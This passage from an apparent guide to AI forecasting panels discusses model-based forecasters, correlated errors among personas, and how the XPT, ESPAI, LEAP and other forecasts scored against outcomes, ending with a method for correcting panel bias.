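| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), but the bots could still be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring. Four of the ten professionals finished the summer above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An organiser therefore can't assume that any available model will forecast this well, or that adding more models will help.

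The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes the models' success mainly to speed, because a model can do a week of his research in half an hour and look up a base rate for nearly every step. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, adds that models are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

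### Why agreement between personas is weak evidence

Averaging a human panel helps because its members make partly different mistakes. Giving a language model different personas adds very little of this variety. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 economics personas and had each answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The model was about as accurate as the human panel, but no more accurate with personas than without them. For inflation in the current year, the human forecasts typically had a standard deviation of 0.164 percentage points, compared with 0.030 for the personas. In a typical round, at least half the personas gave exactly the same number. Hansen and colleagues earlier found that personas improved accuracy on the equivalent US survey, so they may sometimes help, but they still agree mostly because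 the same model produces all their answers.

Lorenz and Fritz found the same pattern in their ransomware study. In the first round, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4, but the gap between personas shrank to 0.5, so the final round of one panel, seen alone, would look like expert consensus.

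Instructions can give personas more varied starting opinions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes simulated policy discussions in which personas built from real people's survey answers began with more varied opinions than human groups did. But the personas then converged on which considerations mattered, whereas human groups tend to converge on what they prefer.

Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem, because they also share many errors. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. By the earlier formula for panels with correlated errors, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error of a single forecast by 8% if the correlation is 0.77, and by 32% if it is 0.2.

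That comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. Two forecasters who separately give a surprising event a 10% chance will both be wrong by 90 points when it happens, so some correlation is unavoidable on yes-or-no questions. Rough estimates of known quantities avoid this problem, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) still reports correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between small models' errors after adjusting for extreme values. Averaging 15 models would have cut their bias by a factor of nearly four if their errors had been independent, but on some sets of questions it didn't reduce the bias at all. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

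Exchanging forecasts may still make different models slightly more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, showed each model the others' forecasts and reasons, and had them forecast again. When the three models were different and had the same information, the exchange improved accuracy by about 4% (p = 0.017). It did not help groups made up of three copies of one model. The result is tentative because they made four such comparisons, and there is roughly a 7% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

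### Published opinion and unfamiliar questions

A model asked when human-level AI will arrive has probably been trained on the ESPAI results, forum debates and news reports about both. If it answers 2047, it may be repeating the survey, in which case an organiser who treats the answer as confirmation is counting the same researchers twice. Spiro thinks models have inherited human biases from their training text. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors varied by subject in much the same way as models' errors do (a correlation of 0.87), but with only five subjects this could be chance.

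Models can do more than recall what they have read. Both cyberattack studies that Lorenz and Fritz repeated came out after the models' training data ended. Giving GPT-5.1 newer observations of ice sheets lowered its sea-level estimates by 11% to 28%. This shows that the model used the evidence, but nobody knows whether it moved its estimates by the right amount.

Language models are also weak on conditional questions, which organisers use to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models still trailed the best superforecasters.

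Causal questions are harder still, because the forecaster has to separate what a condition would cause from what it is only evidence of. The institute is studying whether models can distinguish the two by having them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. A game is much simpler than a labour market, so the results may not carry over.

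Alexander also doubts that forecasting skill carries over to AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He counts that forecast among a series of underestimates. Neither models nor people have a track record on questions about 2045.

### Keeping people on the panel

Speed and Metwally's hybrid design uses a model to support a small human panel. A facilitator chooses trusted sources, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises them and answers a set of items. Six senior experts then rate the same items and explain their ratings, so they spend their time judging instead of searching the literature. The facilitator compares their reasons as well as their ratings.

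Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents on health, using only evidence from before each study. Its training data may have included some of those conclusions, and restricting its sources wouldn't remove what it had already learned. On two sets of questions about exercise training, the six experts reached consensus on more than 90% of items, but consensus was loosely defined. Differing ratings could count as "conditional consensus" if the facilitator judged the reasons compatible. Gemini's answers lacked the practical knowledge that experts had gained from experience. None of this tested forecasting. Both researchers did the work at Google, which makes Gemini.

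For AI forecasts, the hybrid design's main advantage over a simulated panel is that the judgements still come from people with different employers, training and sources. Its main danger is that the model influences all of them at once, a risk that the AI-written summaries in the MIT Delphi study also carried. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting everyone's first answers before showing any model output, and then asking the model for the strongest argument against the panel's median.

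Panellists may also consult models privately, and many would consult the same few. Spiro found no clear sign that model use had shifted forecasts on Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Organisers should ask panellists which models they used and when.

The evidence supports using models to find base rates, check questions for ambiguous wording before people see them, and update an assessment when new data arrive. Models can also give provisional estimates for the many small quantities in a risk model, if those quantities are close to something already measured. For short-range questions, a well-tested AI system is a reasonable additional forecaster. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets a good example by showing forecasts by AI systems from three AI companies beside those of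 experts and the Metaculus community, and including the systems' reasons.

An organiser shouldn't use a simulated panel in place of people to forecast when human-level AI will arrive or how it will affect society, or count 50 personas as 50 panellists. To measure uncertainty, the organiser should follow Lorenz and Fritz's recommendation to look at the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between base models, rather than the spread of final answers. If two models given the same evidence produce estimates of 27 and 175 attackers, the organiser should publish both figures and find out why they differ before averaging them.

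## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Once some questions have resolved, an organiser can compare the panel's forecasts with what happened. This is the only direct test of the earlier decisions, from choosing panellists to pooling their answers. The comparison is easy to do badly, because people remember only the spectacularly wrong forecasts.

### How to score a panel

The organiser should write the scoring rule before any outcomes are known, and apply it to every question on a fixed date. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance each year for any that haven't yet happened. After two years about 13 will have happened, all of them long before the panel's median date. A critic who scored only those 13 would conclude that the panel always underestimates progress. The organiser should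 instead score all 100 against the probability that the panel's forecasts imply for the scoring date, here 13%.

Organisers should compare groups only on questions that both answered. Errors in dollars and errors in percentages can't be averaged directly, so the usual solution is to measure how many standard deviations each person's error was above or below the average for that question. The comparison should also include two simple rules, one that always forecasts no change and one that extends the recent trend. If a panel's forecasts are no more accurate than these rules, they add little, though the panel's reasoning may still be useful.

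To check whether the panel's errors lean in one direction, which an average score doesn't show, the organiser can count how often the outcome was above the panel's median. With ten independent questions and an unbiased panel, nine or more outcomes would be above the median only about 1% of the time. But AI questions are rarely independent, so the count can overstate the evidence of bias.

### Four months of debate

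The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Everyone forecast the chance of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Participants also answered some of 45 other questions, many about nearer events such as AI benchmark scores.

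Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the tournament's four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid people for accuracy on nearer-term questions, for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

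The table gives the median forecasts at the end. In the rows about a single threat, the experts are specialists in that threat.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
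| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 25% | 2–3% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed on natural disasters, where there is a long record, so the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. The groups were also fairly close on the pace of AI. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. As in METR's later pilot, they disagreed far more about how such systems would affect the world.

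Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when no feedback is coming that could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

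The debate may also have been poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Readers there also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI a grave danger, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may come from who was recruited and who stayed.

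A follow-up study tested whether better discussion would have closed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly converged. They also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected the answer to even the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

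Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. An organiser who had asked only about outcomes by 2100 would have missed how close these longer-term forecasts were.

### The tournament's first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, summarises the scoring of XPT's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of 172 had resolved by the institute's count, which presumably treats each date in a question as a separate item. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters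 and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
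| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, they count as one surprise and the ratio is closer to three, which is probably nearer the truth.

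The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate only on AI. An overall score hides this difference, so an organiser should report accuracy separately for each subject.

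Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules are hard to beat.

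The organisers had also hoped to find out whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-run risks, so it gives no reason to favour either the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Researchers still use these forecasts because they have nothing better. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, calls them the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes but warns that they may be wrong.

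More of XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would surprise the superforecasters much more, but it would settle only one question, which depends on a single person's opinion.

### How the surveys of AI researchers did

ESPAI's early record is good. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Of those whose dates he could compare with events, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of, because AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

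The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones, and its forecasts look very poor. AI had reached nine of them, all before the median date, and eight came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. This is partly because the forecasts were scored too soon. The earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing before then, so no milestone could yet have been late. The eight extreme cases are harder to excuse, because with good calibration only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before their 10% dates.

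However, those eight cases aren't separate mistakes, because ChatGPT alone reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years. Several others, including expert-level poker, had happened before the survey began, yet respondents still forecast them for later years. Alexander suspects that many people give a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, halfway between what a fixed date (no change) and a fixed wait (six years) would produce.

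The largest miss was in mathematics. ESPAI's median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd dates the first AI solution to September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's AI, Claude, and that a computer can check step by step.

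LEAP's experts correctly judged a solution more likely than not, at 60%, but their forecast covered 15 years and the solution took about one. ESPAI's date was much worse. A respondent with a median of 2054 who spread the chance of a solution evenly over time would have given it only about a 4% chance of arriving by November 2026.

Even so, some forecasts that underestimated the mathematics may score well. Dan Mayland allowed for the two-year wait in the prize rules when he gave 2% for 2027. A proof from late 2026 can't win acceptance before late 2028, so his forecast should earn an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Todd calls his estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but it would also score well if he was answering the same question. An organiser who wants to know whether panellists foresaw the mathematics should score the date of the proof as well as the date of the prize.

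### LEAP's near-term forecasts

LEAP's panel also underestimated progress on coding. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five of them. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to establish that the model reached that level four years early.

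AI also progressed faster than forecast on the time-horizon question from spring 2026. LEAP's three groups gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success at the end of the year, and a model had reached that range by May.

METR's most recent assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% success. LEAP's question used 80% success, which limits models to much shorter tasks. For GPT-5, the figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. If that ratio still held, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%, well above all three of LEAP's medians.

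METR had also changed the test by then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A forecast made in April therefore referred to a slightly different measurement from the November one. The question should have specified which version of the test would settle it, or what would happen if METR replaced that version.

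The size of such an error is also hard to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An error of a factor of two may therefore be small in one part of the range and large in another.

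Grading a forecast too early can mislead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, though that measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the November figure was 27 hours, close to the original median. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still within the middle range.

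### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers a wider range of forecasters. Todd concludes that, over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
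|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
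| Effects on GDP and employment by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly surpasses people. Several of its authors had no academic credentials in the field. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and counts it among the most accurate forecasts. That average includes revenue, which grew faster than the scenario predicted, and coding scores and time horizons, which grew more slowly. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread noticed that one of the scenario's projections put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. The actual horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

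The scenario's record is good evidence that people without credentials can forecast AI well. It is weaker evidence that these particular forecasters have a special skill, because many people published predictions in early 2025 and this scenario is famous partly because events matched it. The scenario also described the course of events its authors thought was the single most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

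Todd chose which forecasts to discuss without a rule fixed in advance, and he included his own. To his credit, he is open about his misses, but readers can't tell how many forecasts he left out. The groups also weren't all answering the same questions, and a company leader's remark in an interview is hard to compare with a superforecaster's probability. The review also has the timing problem, since events can already have shown a forecast for 2030 to be too slow, but can't yet have shown it to be too fast. The main finding still holds because several of the misses are so large, but these problems make the ranking of the groups less certain.

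### Forecasts for 2025 that were mostly right

Epoch AI reviewed a set of forecasts that proved much more accurate. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly enthusiasts who found the survey online, about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
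|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

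About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly what good calibration requires. Nicholas Carlini found his readers overconfident, and this group did far better, but five outcomes are too few to establish that it was calibrated.

The respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They underestimated revenue by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even with the correct one their forecasts would still have been too low, because revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many had assumed growth of two to three times. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score on these questions was 0.26, about the same as for answering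 50% every time.

These results and Todd's figures show how much the choice of panel matters. The enthusiasts, who did not claim to represent anybody, correctly expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. LEAP's carefully recruited panel forecast too low. Todd, who joined it that August, forecast 32% by the end of 2026, and even that was higher than most of the panel. The enthusiasts may have been right partly because they answered just after OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose FrontierMath score was far above any earlier one. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the announcement were much too low.

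Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were very slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). As in XPT, short-range accuracy didn't indicate whose long-range view was right.

The forecasts of small effects on GDP and employment have also held up. The forecasters deserve some credit, because many people were predicting mass unemployment. But anyone using the simplest rule would also have predicted no large change by now, and nearly everyone on these panels did, so being right about this does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

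### Why a bigger panel would not have helped

Pooling forecasts cancels independent errors but not shared ones, and XPT's two groups erred in the same direction on AI. Averaging the two groups would have given the four outcomes in the table a probability of 17%, better than the superforecasters' 10% but worse than the experts' 25%. No weighted average of the two could have done better than the experts alone. Extremising would have lowered the probabilities further.

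Agreement among panellists is poor evidence that their forecast is right. Before the outcomes are known, the best check is to compare the panel's median forecast with an extrapolation of the recent trend and ask panellists to explain the difference. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because he often placed them halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He also didn't appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

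### Correcting for past errors

XPT in 2022, ESPAI in 2022 and 2024, and LEAP in 2025 and 2026 all tended to underestimate what AI systems could do. An organiser could correct for this by shifting a panel's next forecasts toward more capable AI.

The direction of a panel's errors can change over time and from one subject to another. ESPAI's 2016 forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction, so a correction based on them would not have improved the 2022 survey's forecasts. After o3, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 30% below the eventual score to about 10% above it. Forecasters also overestimated climate technology, public concern about AI and how much language models would help novices in a laboratory. A correction based on benchmark forecasts could therefore make forecasts about wages worse, and it may not suit every kind of AI ability.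 According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, although the same models were improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers.

The number of independent errors is also small. Most of the misses come from the same few years and may have one cause, that progress sped up and nobody knew whether it would last. A standard statistical remedy is to apply only part of the past error. Let ē be the average past error, measured in doublings, so that −1 means events took half as long as forecast. The share of it to apply is

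k = τ² / (τ² + s²/m)

where m is the number of independent episodes, s is how much the error varied between them, and τ is how large a lasting bias the organiser thought plausible beforehand. The corrected wait is the panel's wait multiplied by 2^(k × ē).

As an invented example, suppose a panel's median date for some event is 2050, 24 years away, and that ē = −1, s = 1 and τ = 0.5. With two independent episodes, k is one third and the corrected date is 2045. With twenty, k is 0.83 and the corrected date is about 2040. This shows why the number of independent episodes matters so much more than the number of questions. For AI forecasts, the number of episodes is probably closer to two than to twenty.

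Panellists may also have corrected themselves already, as Todd had by the end of 2025. An organiser who adjusts their new answers would then correct for the same errors twice. Only the panellists know how far they have already changed their minds, so it is better to show them their own record on each subject before they answer, and then not adjust their answers.

If the organiser adjusts the forecasts, the correction should apply only to questions like those that produced the errors, such as benchmark scores a year or two ahead. The organiser should set the formula in advance and publish the uncorrected forecast beside the corrected one. When the questions resolve, the organiser can score both forecasts with the same rule to see whether the correction helped.
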